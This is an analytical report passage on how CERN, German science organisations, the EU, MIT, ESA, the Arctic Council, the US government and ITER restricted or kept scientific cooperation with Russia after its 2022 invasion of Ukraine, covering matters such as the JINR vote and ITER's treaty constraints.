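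CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) states that the Council decided in June not to terminate the agreement at its expiry on 27 January 2025, but gives no vote count. T-invariant, in the article that Meduza republished, reported that 13 of the 23 member states had voted to end it, when 16 were needed. Swissinfo also reported that the proposal had fallen short of two-thirds, with many countries abstaining and only Hungary clearly opposed. If both reports are accurate, the other nine states abstained or did not vote.

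T-invariant's claim about Germany is hard to check because the outlet gave no vote count for March. Germany's vote alone could have changed the result only if 15 other states had voted to end the agreement. In that case, support would have fallen by at least two votes by June, despite what T-invariant describes as a diplomatic effort to win over more governments. Perhaps the source meant that other governments followed Germany's lead. None of the accounts explains why Germany, which had led the cuts in scientific ties in 2022, abstained.

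The June count also suggests that governments distinguished between JINR and Russia. The Geneva Observer reported 17 votes for ending the agreement with Russia in December 2023, so at least four of those governments did not vote to end JINR's six months later. Bulgaria, Germany and Romania may have been among them, since all three have formal ties to JINR and none was reported to have abstained in December. But this is a guess, and all three had also limited their own cooperation with the institute.

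So it is a little misleading to say that CERN chose to keep the agreement. If 13 states voted to end it, at most ten can have wanted to keep it. Had the agreement needed a fresh vote to continue, it would almost certainly have lapsed. (Another intergovernmental body, the fusion project ITER in France, has kept Russia as a full member.)

### What continues under the agreement

Gianotti (2024), in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*, told CERN's staff that JINR would continue to take part in the laboratory's activities but that the measures of March 2022 would stay in place. People already working on joint projects can therefore continue, but the two sides cannot start new ones. CERN allows JINR scientists to extend their existing contracts until 27 January 2030, when the agreement's current term ends.

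CERN's remaining relations with JINR seem more than symbolic, although Marsollier called them that. According to Hryn'ova, CERN's own database showed in November 2025 that 244 JINR researchers and family members had access to its sites and another 80 researchers had access to its computing systems. JINR also belongs to the worldwide computing network that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider. Still, the number of researchers will shrink as people retire or leave, because CERN does not accept replacements.

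The restrictions apply to everyone at JINR, whatever their nationality. A former employee told The Insider that the institute had Chinese, Vietnamese, German and Czech staff. A Vietnamese physicist who took a job in Dubna today could not join a CERN experiment through JINR, although Vietnam is a member of the institute and had no part in the invasion. In effect, CERN treats JINR as an international organisation by keeping the agreement, but restricts who may come much as it would for a Russian institute.

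### The case for keeping the link

The legal argument is that JINR has its own members and its own agreement with CERN, and that most of those members took no part in the invasion. Ending the agreement would have penalised Armenia, Egypt and Kazakhstan for Russia's actions. László Lengyel, a Hungarian official who sits on the CERN Council, told Swissinfo that his country's position was not political and that it simply wanted to continue a research collaboration that worked well.

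Others valued the link mainly for what it might allow later. Hannes Jung, a German particle physicist and co-founder of the Science4Peace Forum, told Physics Today that it was good to maintain "this channel of communication and collaboration". Keeping the agreement also has a practical advantage, because the Council can lift its restrictions on JINR with another decision, whereas Russia would have to negotiate a new agreement. Gerson Sher, the veteran of American-Soviet scientific programmes, was less worried about losing the channel, because he expected relationships to resume once the war ended.

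The restrictions weaken the argument for a channel. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who grew up in Dubna, said a joint CERN-JINR summer school had inspired him as a student. He feared that young physicists without such chances would turn to China, or use their skills in ways that support Russia's military. The agreement doesn't help them, because CERN admits only people who were already involved. By 2030 the channel will connect CERN with an older and smaller group of physicists, who may have few students to pass their contacts on to.

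### The case against

Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine at the CERN Council, made the most serious accusation. He had been the Ukrainian government's representative at JINR for most of the period from 1997 to 2022. In June 2024 he told The Times that the institute was a "backdoor" through which Russian spies got access to the latest science. CERN's press office answered that the laboratory was peaceful and open. T-invariant's and Meduza's accounts of the interview mention no specific case of spying, so the accusation is hard to assess. The reports of passes issued through JINR are about access for ordinary physicists whose own institutes CERN had shut out, rather than for spies.

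On 13 June 2024, a week before the vote, Vladimir Putin visited Dubna and ceremonially started up NICA, the institute's new collider. A JINR physicist told T-invariant that this was a routine test of circuits and magnets presented as a launch. Putin told visiting scientists that Russia was not closing anything and was open to cooperation. But Swissinfo reports that he afterwards called joint work by science and industry crucial to the country's security. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, also attended. Hryn'ova sent quotations from the meeting to a CERN mailing list, with links to the Kremlin's website, and concluded that JINR served Russia's military industry.

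Although the president's visit does not show what research JINR does, it made the institute harder to present as independent of the Russian state. Physicists who spoke to T-invariant doubted that the visit would help the institute's case.

Hryn'ova's 2026 study is the most detailed account of JINR's military connections. JINR is across the Volga from the Raduga design bureau, which develops cruise missiles, and the plant that makes them. Russia has fired these missiles at Ukrainian cities. On 8 July 2024, less than three weeks after the Council's vote, one of them hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv.

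The best-documented connection is training. JINR's leaders helped found Dubna's university in 1994, and the institute's physicists teach there. Figures from 2009 show that about 10 per cent of the graduates hired by local enterprises each year went to Raduga and 30 per cent to JINR. From 1999 to 2015, JINR scientists also taught an electronics course to train specialists for both employers. In 2021 JINR and Raduga began a joint project to build housing in the town.

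JINR reported in 2014 that its engineers had tested trigger modules, the electronics that control when a detector records, both at a CERN accelerator and at the missile maker Raduga, where a military representative supervised. JINR was evidently using Raduga's test equipment, but the report does not show that Raduga gained anything from CERN.

JINR has more recent projects with civilian uses and possible military ones. It is working on a drone powered by hydrogen fuel cells with a company from the AFK Sistema group, which owned a military drone maker until 2022. It is also developing radiation detectors with a company affiliated with Rostec, the state conglomerate that makes most of Russia's land, air and naval weapons. Hryn'ova writes that JINR's long cooperation with Dubna's arms makers made possible the recent rapid improvements in Russian missiles and bombs. Her evidence does not support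 this. She shows that JINR helped train the arms makers' workforce over decades, but she does not trace any weapon to research at JINR, let alone at CERN.

The study is more convincing on occupied Ukraine, where the evidence concerns JINR's own conduct. The institute owns a resort near Alushta in Crimea, has regularly described it as in Russia, and held an event for young scientists there in June 2025. Its research plan for 2026 lists a physics institute in occupied Donetsk that uses the name and premises of a Ukrainian institute that had moved away. The CERN Council had condemned Russian institutes for statements supporting the invasion, and working with institutes that the occupiers have taken over seems at least as serious. Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR on 8 August 2025, more than a year after the Council's vote.

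### Kovalchuk's ban

Some powerful Russians also opposed the link. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, who had called the break with CERN a gift, forbade his staff to seek "loopholes" at CERN or affiliate with JINR. Meduza reports that several scientists confirmed the ban to T-invariant. The ban also covered the research institutes and universities controlled by or affiliated with Kurchatov. Most of these employ specialists in CERN's fields, who were the people most likely to use JINR to return to CERN.

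The order is known only from these unnamed scientists, but Kovalchuk explained his thinking in public. In an interview in late 2024, he called the idea of JINR as a neutral affiliation a Western scheme to exploit Russian scientists, and said that Russia "categorically refuses" to cooperate in that way. T-invariant's sources also attributed Putin's visit to Dubna to Kovalchuk. One of them, a group leader at ATLAS, said that Kovalchuk had left the agreement "effectively neutered".

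It is hard to say how many people the ban kept away, because CERN was refusing new JINR contracts anyway. Not everyone in the Russian state shared Kovalchuk's view. In March 2026 Andrey Omelchuk, the deputy science minister who chairs JINR's finance committee, promised the institute money, staff and help for Russian and foreign teams to join major projects, according to JINR (2026). But Kovalchuk controlled many of the physicists who might have benefited from the link, and the CERN Council could not make Russian institutes use the agreement it had kept in force.

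### Where the link stands in late 2026

The agreement and the March 2022 restrictions remain in force. CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the record of its June meeting, lists no decision on JINR.

JINR may change before the Council returns to the question. In March 2026 its member governments set up a working group to revise the Charter. If the new text gives Russia more formal control, the legal argument for treating JINR as an international body will be weaker. To end the agreement when its term expires in January 2030, CERN would have to give notice by late July 2029. Otherwise the agreement will renew until 2035.

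## The German freeze on cooperation with Russian state institutions

Germany's leading science organisations called for a halt to cooperation with Russian state institutions one day after the invasion. No country announced scientific sanctions earlier, according to Science|Business' *Germany sets out new details of scientific sanctions against Russia* (2022). CERN, by comparison, took almost three years to end its agreements with Russia. Germany had a lot to lose, because only one other country published more papers jointly with Russia.

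No single body could order all German universities and institutes to stop working with Russia, so the freeze came about through a recommendation, requests from ministries and conditions that funders attached to grants.

### The Alliance's recommendation

The Alliance of Science Organisations is a group of ten German bodies that takes joint positions on science policy. Its members include the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest research funder, and the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), which gives scholarships for study and research abroad. The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents the universities, is also a member, as are the Max Planck Society and the Helmholtz Association, which run their own research institutes.

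The organisations agreed on the day of the invasion to end political and institutional contacts with Russia, the president of the DAAD, Joybrato Mukherjee, recalled in 2026. They published their position the next day, 25 February 2022, in the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany's *Solidarity with partners in Ukraine* (2022). It had four parts:

- Freeze academic cooperation with state institutions and companies in Russia immediately, until further notice.
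- Let no more German research money benefit Russia.
- Hold no joint events on research or research policy.
- Start no new cooperation projects for the time being.

All four were recommendations. The Alliance wrote that its member organisations and their institutions would have to make the decisions, so the statement did not by itself stop any project.

Most Russian universities and research institutes belong to the state. Because the recommendation covered companies as well as state institutions, it applied to nearly every organisation in Russia that a German scientist was likely to work with. It did not cover individuals, and the Alliance expressed solidarity with Russian colleagues who were horrified by the invasion.

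The Alliance gave reasons much like those of the CERN Council. It called the invasion an attack on freedom, democracy and self-determination, which it said were the basis of academic freedom. It did not mention military uses of research. It admitted that the measures would hurt long-running projects and that problems such as climate change and infectious diseases required international cooperation.

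### What the governments did

On the same day, the federal research ministry (BMBF) published a statement titled *Successful projects with the Russian Federation and Belarus* (BMBF, 2022). The ministry halted its cooperation with Russia in research and vocational training, froze all current and planned activities, and ruled out new ones until further notice. It did the same for Belarus, which the Alliance had not mentioned.

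On 17 March the ministry issued *Sprachregelung zur weiteren Zusammenarbeit mit Russland und Belarus* (BMBF, 2022), its guidelines for answering questions about the new policy. In them, the ministry said that German efforts aimed to "isolate the Russian government to the greatest possible extent", an aim that does not appear in CERN's resolutions. The ministry was also worried about technology transfer, so it stopped projects in which technology or know-how passed to Russia or might do so. It continued to pay for German partners' work in Germany where there was no such risk.

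The ministry made exceptions for treaties. Russia was a partner in two large research facilities in Germany: the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, and FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt. The ministry promised to honour its obligations under international law at both and to settle the next steps with the other partner countries. The distinction between bilateral and treaty-based cooperation might help explain why Germany reportedly abstained in a vote on the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) two years later, though no source makes the connection.

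Another exception covered international forums where Germany could not exclude Russia, such as the G20, or where exclusion was "not in our interest". The ministry gave nuclear safety as its example of the second kind. Cooperation in these forums was to continue at the lowest possible level, and German representatives were to condemn Russia's conduct while taking part. This is probably the most relevant passage in the German documents for anyone planning AI safety talks, because the ministry was prepared to keep working with a government it wanted to isolate when Germany needed the result.

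The German constitution protects academic freedom, so the ministry asked universities and research organisations to follow its example and suspend their agreements with Russian partners as far as the law allowed, but left the final decision to them. State governments, which provide most of the universities' basic funding, made similar requests. In a press release of 1 March, *Krieg in der Ukraine* (2022), Baden-Württemberg's science ministry (the Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst) announced a review of all academic ties with Russia, which were to end wherever this was defensible. The government and universities of North Rhine-Westphalia jointly called for ties to be suspended until further notice, according to the text published by BICC, a peace research institute in Bonn.

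It is unclear how freely the universities and institutes chose to cut ties. Stratmann (2022), in *Statement by the President of the Max Planck Society*, wrote that the situation "leaves us no choice" and that Germany would apply sanctions in research, which suggests the decision was not his society's to make. Science|Business reported complaints from some European university leaders that governments were undermining their autonomy by telling them to halt cooperation. But at least some institutions needed little persuading. Freie Universität Berlin suspended its Russian partnerships on 25 February, three weeks before the ministry issued its guidelines.

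### A joint project under the DFG's rules

On 2 March the DFG suspended all the German-Russian research projects it funded. On 8 March it explained the practical effects in *Information Regarding German-Russian Proposals and Cooperation Projects* (2022).

Suppose a German and a Russian group were developing a new material together, with the German group funded by the DFG and the Russian group by the Russian Science Foundation, a state funder. Under the DFG's rules, the two groups had to immediately stop exchanging data, samples, equipment and research material. The German group could not travel to Russia or hold a workshop with its partners. A Russian chemist already visiting the German laboratory could finish the visit, but the group could not invite anyone else from Russia.

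The DFG guaranteed funding for the German share of every joint project and wanted the work to continue as far as possible without the Russian partners. It left the project leader in Germany to decide whether that was feasible. This can't have been feasible for some projects, such as those where the Russian group made the samples that the German group measured.

The DFG also accepted no proposals to renew German-Russian projects, stopped processing those it had already received, and ruled out bridge funding. A project that could not continue without its Russian partners would therefore have ended when its grant ran out, even though the DFG had only suspended the cooperation.

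In this example the Russian Science Foundation could keep paying the Russian group, since the DFG did not control the foundation's money. But in some larger programmes the DFG paid the Russian researchers directly, and it stopped those payments.

As at CERN, the restrictions depended on a scientist's affiliation. The limits on travel and visits also applied to projects without a Russian funder if a researcher employed at a Russian institution took part. The DFG's instructions did not cover private contact or joint papers, but some institutions, such as the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, made their own rules on these.

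Pavel Troshin, a chemist at a Russian state institute, had just won Russian funding for his part in a German-Russian project on solar cells for communication satellites when the German side suspended its work. He told Reuters in 2022 that cutting out Russian scientists was "really counter-productive" because joint projects were meant to benefit the whole world. Reuters did not name the German funder, so the DFG's rules may not have applied to his project.

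The DFG had funded more than 300 German-Russian projects in the previous three years, worth over €110 million. That is roughly €370,000 per project and about €37 million a year, or around 1 per cent of the DFG's budget. Press reports sometimes overstate the loss to Russian science by citing the full €110 million. That sum covers three years of projects, some of which had probably finished by March 2022, and the DFG continued to pay the German share. For most Russian groups, the greater loss was probably access to German data, equipment and colleagues.

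### How institutes and universities applied the recommendation

According to its *Call for Peace and Support for Ukraine*, the Max Planck Society put all its collaborations with Russian institutions on hold but let its scientists keep up bilateral contacts because many Russian researchers rejected the war. Its institutes adopted the freeze. The Max Planck Institute for Chemical Energy Conversion, for example, announced that it was following both Stratmann's recommendation and the declaration in North Rhine-Westphalia.

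The freeze did the most harm to research that could only take place in Russia. About two-thirds of the world's permafrost region is there. Since 2013 the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry had supported continuous measurements of how fast the permafrost is thawing and how much methane it releases at the Northeast Science Station, on the Kolyma River in Siberia. In 2022 the institute froze the money that paid the station's staff and maintained the instruments. A Max Planck spokesman told Reuters that the measurements would probably be interrupted, although Russian colleagues were trying to keep the station running. German scientists could still talk to these colleagues, but this did not replace the frozen funding.

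The large research centres that make up the Helmholtz Association announced their own measures. The German Aerospace Center ended its bilateral cooperation with Russia on 3 March (DLR, 2022). Four days later, the Jülich research centre halted its cooperation with both Russia and Belarus (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *War in Ukraine*, 2022). Jülich did not limit this to state institutions, so on paper it went further than the Alliance had recommended. It also quoted a letter to staff from Helmholtz's president, Otmar Wiestler, who wrote that scientific organisations had to stand up for democracy and human rights in such a situation. One of the most visible losses came when Germany switched off its telescope on the Russian-German space observatory Spektr-RG (Orlova, *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, 2026).

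The universities varied more. HRK had joined in the Alliance's statement, but its own first response was milder. It said it would explore how to continue and shape academic relations with Ukraine and Russia, Research Professional News reported. Individual universities were often firmer:

- Freie Universität Berlin (2022) suspended its partnerships, including a strategic one with St Petersburg University, and closed its Moscow office for the time being. Russians could still apply to study there.
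- The Technical University of Berlin stopped payments to Russian partners and no longer granted scientists in Russia rights to use its research results.
- Universität Potsdam (2022) suspended its partnerships outright but its research projects only "as a rule", which left room for exceptions.

DAAD gave universities a further reason to comply. It expected them to suspend all DAAD-funded projects with partner institutions in Russia and Belarus, and it stopped paying for Germans to study or do research in Russia.

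Orlova, who heads the Russian science outlet T-invariant, writes that Freie Universität and the Technical University "severed" their Russian ties, but both had announced a suspension. The German organisations have also blurred the difference. HRK describes universities as suspending cooperation "until further notice", but its list of what this includes begins with the "termination" of joint research projects, exchanges and study programmes. A university can revive a dormant partnership agreement with a letter, but restarting a closed joint degree programme takes new students, staff and money.

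### The DFG's risk recommendations of 2023

In September 2023 the DFG published recommendations for all international projects, especially those with partners in authoritarian countries, in DFG's *Dealing with Risks in International Research Cooperation* (2023). Applicants now have to weigh the risks of a project against its benefits and explain their reasoning in the proposal. The greater the risk, or even the appearance of one, the more detailed the justification has to be. DFG's *Potential Risks of International Cooperation* puts eight questions to them, which come down to the following:

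- Does the field depend on the partner country, and are there other possible partners?
- Could third parties misuse the results?
- Do the partners have aims beyond the project, and what could they use the results for?
- Does the partner institution do research for military or similar purposes?
- Might the partner country systematically intercept research data or experience?
- Does anything prevent a written agreement on the project?
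- Is there reason to think that such an agreement would have no legal effect?
- Could there be limits on academic freedom, such as on publishing the results?

Applicants are also to set out the project's benefits, including what they expect to learn and whether they could learn it any other way. They may count side benefits, such as supporting individuals in a difficult political environment, and the risk of leaving important research undone. The DFG accepts that applicants won't be able to answer every question, partly because some partners are secretive, and asks them to be open about what they don't know. Reviewers check whether the assessment is plausible, and the committee that awards the grant must be convinced that the project is justifiable.

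In its recommendations, the DFG deliberately drew no general "red lines" against particular countries, institutions or topics. Its president, Katja Becker, explained in a press release that freedom of research has high constitutional value. Yet the DFG was still refusing joint projects with Russia, which is hard to describe as anything other than a red line against a country. The recommendations do not mention Russia and did not replace the freeze. In practice they apply to partners elsewhere, most obviously China.

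The approach was not only a response to the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. DAAD had published the first edition of a similar guide for universities in December 2020. In the preface to a later edition, *KIWi Compass No red lines*, Mukherjee cites the invasion as one of several reasons for more careful risk management, along with tensions with China.

The freeze and the risk assessment can lead to very different results. The freeze was a response to what the Russian state had done, so it applied equally to the permafrost station and the satellite solar cells. The permafrost measurements would probably do well under the 2023 questions, since they have little military value and can only be made in Russia. The satellite solar cells would raise more concern about who might use them and for what. An institution that mainly fears misuse of its research would find the DFG's questions more useful than a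 freeze, but they offer no way to respond to an invasion as such.

### What remains frozen in 2026

More than four years after the invasion, the freeze on institutional cooperation is still in place. In 2026 the DFG still stated on its website that it had suspended institutional cooperation with Russia and planned no joint calls for proposals with Russian funders. The Max Planck Society's *Russia* and HRK's notice to universities were also unchanged. Organisations sometimes leave old web pages up, but DAAD's press office confirmed in 2026 that money for projects between German universities and Russian partners had been unavailable since February 2022.

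Neither the Alliance nor the DFG set a condition for lifting the freeze when they announced it. The ministry (BMBF) has come closest to stating an official condition. In *Russian Federation and Belarus*, which was on its website in late 2024, it called resuming cooperation "inconceivable" as long as the war continued, but it did not promise to resume cooperation once the war ended. It also noted that some research projects had by then ended permanently, while others had continued without their Russian or Belarusian partners.

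Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin (2022) was more forthcoming, announcing a week into the war that it would resume work with its Russian partners once the conditions were right, which meant above all an end to the war. It left open whether a ceasefire would be enough or Russia would have to withdraw its troops.

The freeze also has no expiry date, so the German organisations can leave their measures in place without voting on them again, whereas the CERN Council had renewal deadlines to meet. A university could resume cooperation on its own, but it would be seen as going first.

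German institutions have little political incentive to work with Russian state institutions. In September 2026 the German government announced that it would end the agreement under which Russia runs its House of Science and Culture in Berlin, according to Berlinboxx's *Bundesregierung plant Schließung des Russischen Hauses in Berlin* (2026). The announcement followed the discovery of a drone loaded with explosives at Leipzig airport.

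### Russian measures against German organisations

Russia's first countermeasure came in April 2022, when its authorities prompted the DFG to close the Moscow office it had run since 2003.

Later the Russian authorities made increasing use of their list of "undesirable organisations", which are banned from operating in Russia. Orlova explains that sharing a listed organisation's links or content can bring a fine, while working for it or giving it money can bring up to five years in prison. When the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was added to the list in March 2025, it contained 207 organisations, 27 of them German (DGAP, 2025). Several were political foundations that also award scholarships or support research.

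Russian prosecutors also declared DAAD undesirable at the end of January 2026, OVD-Info (2026) reports, and the Justice Ministry added it to its list of undesirable organisations on 10 February. DAAD closed its Moscow office and the German Centre for Research and Innovation, which it ran there, and stopped selecting scholarship holders in Russia.

Since 2022 DAAD had refused to fund joint projects or send Germans to Russia, but it had continued to bring individual Russians to Germany, most recently about 170 a year. Russia closed most of this route. About 200 Russians already in Germany kept their scholarships, and others can still apply from third countries. But a lawyer interviewed in T-invariant's *Their Wings Have Been Clipped* (2026) warned that even former scholarship holders could get into trouble over old social media posts that link to DAAD's website. One current holder told the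 outlet they would look for a way to stay in Germany after the scholarship ended, now that DAAD was on the list.

It is unclear whether Russia listed DAAD in retaliation for the freeze. Orlova presents the listings of foreign universities and educational bodies as a response to the end of institutional cooperation. But the Justice Ministry gave no reasons for listing DAAD and acted four years after the freeze began. Russia has also listed the British Council, Yale and the International Baccalaureate, so the DAAD decision looks at least as much like part of a wider campaign against foreign influence as like retaliation.

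Russia has also made it harder for its own scientists to work with foreigners. A June 2025 law allows foreign citizens and organisations to take part in certain kinds of research only if the security service, the FSB, approves beforehand. If the German organisations lifted their freeze, some of the old projects would need the FSB's permission to restart.

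## What other scientific bodies did, from full withdrawal to continued cooperation

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its partnership with a Russian university one day after the invasion. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, still has Russia as a full member and signed a new agreement with a Russian state institute in June 2026. Most other scientific bodies fall between these two.

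### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research funding programme. Groups from several countries apply together, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, signs a grant agreement with them. Russia had no general agreement to take part, so its institutes joined one project at a time.

On 2 March 2022 Mariya Gabriel, then the EU's research commissioner, stopped preparing grant agreements for four projects that involved five Russian organisations (Killeen, *Europe Cuts Ties With Russian Researchers, EU Suspends Funding*). She said the invasion was an attack on freedom, democracy and self-determination, which was almost word for word the reason the German science organisations had given five days earlier. The Commission set out its full policy on 4 March in *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022). It would sign no new contracts with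 Russian organisations. It also suspended payments to them under existing contracts and began to review every ongoing project involving them.

The press release called this a suspension, but in many cases it became permanent. A later research commissioner, Zaharieva (2026), told the European Parliament that the Commission had ended the participation of Russian bodies and suspended their payments case by case. By then the EU's governments had also adopted sanctions that forbid support for any organisation in Russia that is more than 50 per cent publicly owned or controlled. The ban covers most Russian universities and institutes, and the Commission cannot lift it alone, as it could have done with its own policy.

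The ban does not apply to exchanges for individuals, space programmes between governments or cooperation under the ITER agreement. The EU's sanctions lapse unless its governments renew them unanimously at regular intervals. As at CERN, the default therefore favours cooperation, though every government has so far voted to keep the ban.

Some national governments acted at the same time. The Dutch government asked the country's research bodies to freeze cooperation with Russia and Belarus, and they did, but said they regretted the consequences for education and research. Denmark asked its universities to do the same, which its research minister called a "clear signal that aggression leads to isolation". Belgium's university rectors, however, wanted academic cooperation to continue as far as possible.

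### MIT and Skoltech

The Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) is a graduate university outside Moscow. In 2011, while Washington was trying to "reset" relations with Moscow, MIT began helping to set it up at the Russian government's invitation and in consultation with the US State Department. American law enforcement officials and foreign policy experts had long worried that Russia could use the partnership for espionage and technology theft, according to ClickOnDetroit's *MIT severs ties with Russian school after Ukraine invasion* (2022). MIT still extended the partnership for five years in 2019, according to Times Higher Education's *MIT ends Skoltech partnership over Ukraine war*.

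On 25 February 2022 MIT notified Skoltech that it was using its right to terminate the programme. MIT's president, Reif (2022), wrote in *Responding to the tragedy in Ukraine* that "the actions of the Russian government made our choice clear", and did not mention espionage. But MIT had already told a Boston broadcaster that week that it was reviewing all the programme's activities through its process for elevated risks, according to GBH News' *MIT abandons Russian high tech campus partnership in light of Ukraine invasion* (2022). The review may help explain how a large university decided in a day.

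MIT and Skoltech had nine joint projects at the time, all due to run until mid-2023. Skoltech told the Russian news agency Interfax that each side would decide separately whether to keep supporting them (*MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation*, 2022). Reif promised that MIT students could finish their research and that the university would help postdoctoral researchers move to other projects. Skoltech responded mildly in its *Statement concerning annulment of cooperation with MIT* (2022), regretting the break and crediting MIT with a large part in what Skoltech had become.

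The partnership would now be hard to revive. The United States imposed sanctions on Skoltech in August 2022, so MIT would probably need a government licence as well as a new contract. To comply with American law, MIT has left the programme's website unchanged since 22 August 2022 and keeps it online only as a historical record (MIT, 2022).

### The Mars rover and the space station

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the ExoMars rover, Rosalind Franklin, to look for traces of past life on Mars. Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, had developed the landing platform and was to launch the mission on a Proton rocket in late September 2022, according to *European Space Agency suspends Mars rover launch on Russian rocket*. ESA announced that the rover, landing module, carrier spacecraft and launcher had passed their flight readiness reviews.

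ESA's council of member states met on 16 and 17 March 2022. It unanimously acknowledged that ESA could not launch its Mars rover with Roscosmos that year and told the director general, Josef Aschbacher, to suspend the cooperation. He called the launch "practically impossible but also politically impossible" (DW's *ESA won't go to Mars this year* (2022)). Four months later the council told him to end the cooperation on the rover and its landing platform, according to ESA's *Cancelled* (2022). In November the member states decided to replace the Russian parts and aim for a launch in 2028, six years late.

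ESA continued to cooperate with Roscosmos on the International Space Station. When it suspended the ExoMars rover mission, it said the station programme "continues to operate nominally", as Al Jazeera's *European space agency suspends Mars mission with Russia* reports. A rover can be stored for years, but the station had a crew on board, and its Russian and American sections depend on each other. The Russian section helps keep the station in orbit, and the American section supplies most of the electricity. Dmitry Rogozin, then the head of Roscosmos, had warned that sanctions could cause the station to crash.

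### The Arctic Council

The Arctic Council is a forum where the eight states with Arctic territory work together on the environment and development. Much of this work is scientific, such as tracking pollution and sea ice. The council's 1996 founding declaration excludes military security.

Russia held the rotating chair of the Arctic Council when it invaded Ukraine. On 3 March 2022 the other seven member states said they would not travel to Russia for meetings and would pause their participation in all the Council's bodies. In June 2022 they resumed the projects that did not involve Russia. Norway took over the chair in May 2023, and in early 2024 all eight states agreed that the Council's working groups could meet again online, with Russian experts taking part.

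The Arctic Council decides by consensus, so the other seven members could not suspend Russia. They could only stay away, and they could return without a new agreement. About half of the Arctic coastline is Russian, which limits what the other states can learn about the region on their own. Russia had not withdrawn from Ukraine when they returned.

### The US government's guidance

The US government took longer to adopt a general policy than most of its European allies. On 11 June 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance to wind down relationships with research institutions tied to the Russian government. The guidance applied to federal agencies and affiliated organisations, including the national laboratories, which do both civilian and weapons research. These bodies could finish projects begun before the invasion but were not to start new ones. Private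 universities and companies could decide for themselves.

The guidance was stricter than the German freeze in one respect, because it also covered research collaboration with people who still worked for the Russian institutions, even where the employers had no agreement with each other. This left federal scientists less room for individual contact.

The United States nevertheless stayed in ITER alongside Russia. Oak Ridge National Laboratory manages the American share of the project, so at least one US national laboratory kept building parts for the same machine as Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

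### Why Russia is still in ITER

ITER is a project to show that nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, could work as a source of energy. It grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the nuclear energy community through which the EU takes part. Euratom is also the host.

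The members signed the founding treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006, and its text appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The treaty has no article on expulsion, and adding one would take an amendment that every member, including Russia, has to ratify. Under Article 26, any member except the EU, which is the host, may withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, which it had been by October 2017. The members can also end the agreement early, but only if all of them agree.

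Russia can also veto the most important decisions, because the members must agree unanimously on the director-general, the total budget, how they share costs and whether to admit new members. When Britain looked for a way to stay involved in ITER after deciding not to rejoin Euratom, it needed Russia's consent, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023). The members can decide lesser matters, such as the annual budget, by a vote weighted by their contributions.

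The treaty runs for 35 years, until 2042, with the last five set aside for shutting the reactor down. But under the current schedule, experiments with real fusion fuel start only in 2039. The members will therefore have to extend the treaty, by at most ten years, and they must decide unanimously by 2036. Russia could block the extension. So could any government unwilling to keep working with Russia, though it would be giving up the experiments the members built the machine for.

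### Russian parts for ITER

ITER's members contribute mostly equipment. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) puts Russia's share at about 9.1 per cent, the same as that of each of the other five non-European members. Europe pays for almost half. Rosatom and the Russian government both say Russia is developing 25 systems for the reactor.

Russia's contributions to ITER include one of the giant ring magnets that hold the hot plasma in place, the microwave generators that heat it, and some of the panels that face it (ITER (2026)). Russian engineers also make the switching equipment and the resistors that protect the superconducting magnets, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, a summary of a Euronews report. Rosatom set up a plant in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of the superconductors a year.

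Other members could probably make many of these parts. Japan and Europe also supply microwave generators, for example. But they would have to design, build and test the replacements for a project that is already many years late, and there is no second reactor of this kind they could move to. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a Swedish member of the European Parliament, called Russia's membership deeply problematic but wrote that excluding one party was impossible in practice without endangering the whole project.

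Dependence on Russia should shrink as it delivers its parts, because it cannot take back a magnet already in the reactor building. Russian engineers will still be useful for installing and testing the parts.

Russia also has good reasons to stay. *Фальков* (Алешин, 2026) reports that its science minister, Valery Falkov, told a state broadcaster that 90 per cent of Russia's contribution is money invested in Russian companies and research teams. Under the treaty, all members have equal rights to the information and inventions that come out of the reactor project, so Russia gets access to all of them for about an eleventh of the cost.

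### The dispute over ITER in September 2026

In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament's centre-right group asked what the Commission planned to do to end Russia's participation in the ITER fusion reactor project. They pointed out that the EU's plan to stop relying on Russian energy was "silent on fusion energy", according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, a page on a campaign website. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, answered in July that the EU could not exclude Russia and that only Russia could decide to leave, but that its influence was "minimised" (Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*).

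Meanwhile, the ITER Organization was moving closer to Russia. On 4 June 2026 its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, signed an agreement in St Petersburg with Mikhail Kovalchuk's Kurchatov Institute. It covers joint research, exchanging scientific information, training young engineers and jointly supervising doctoral students (ITER, 2026). Barabaschi also accepted an honorary doctorate from the institute. In July Falkov visited the ITER site with a delegation of 20 that included the director of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna.

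The treaty keeps Russia in the project but did not require ITER to sign the Kurchatov agreement. Signing it is hard to reconcile with Jørgensen's assurance that Russian influence was being kept to a minimum.

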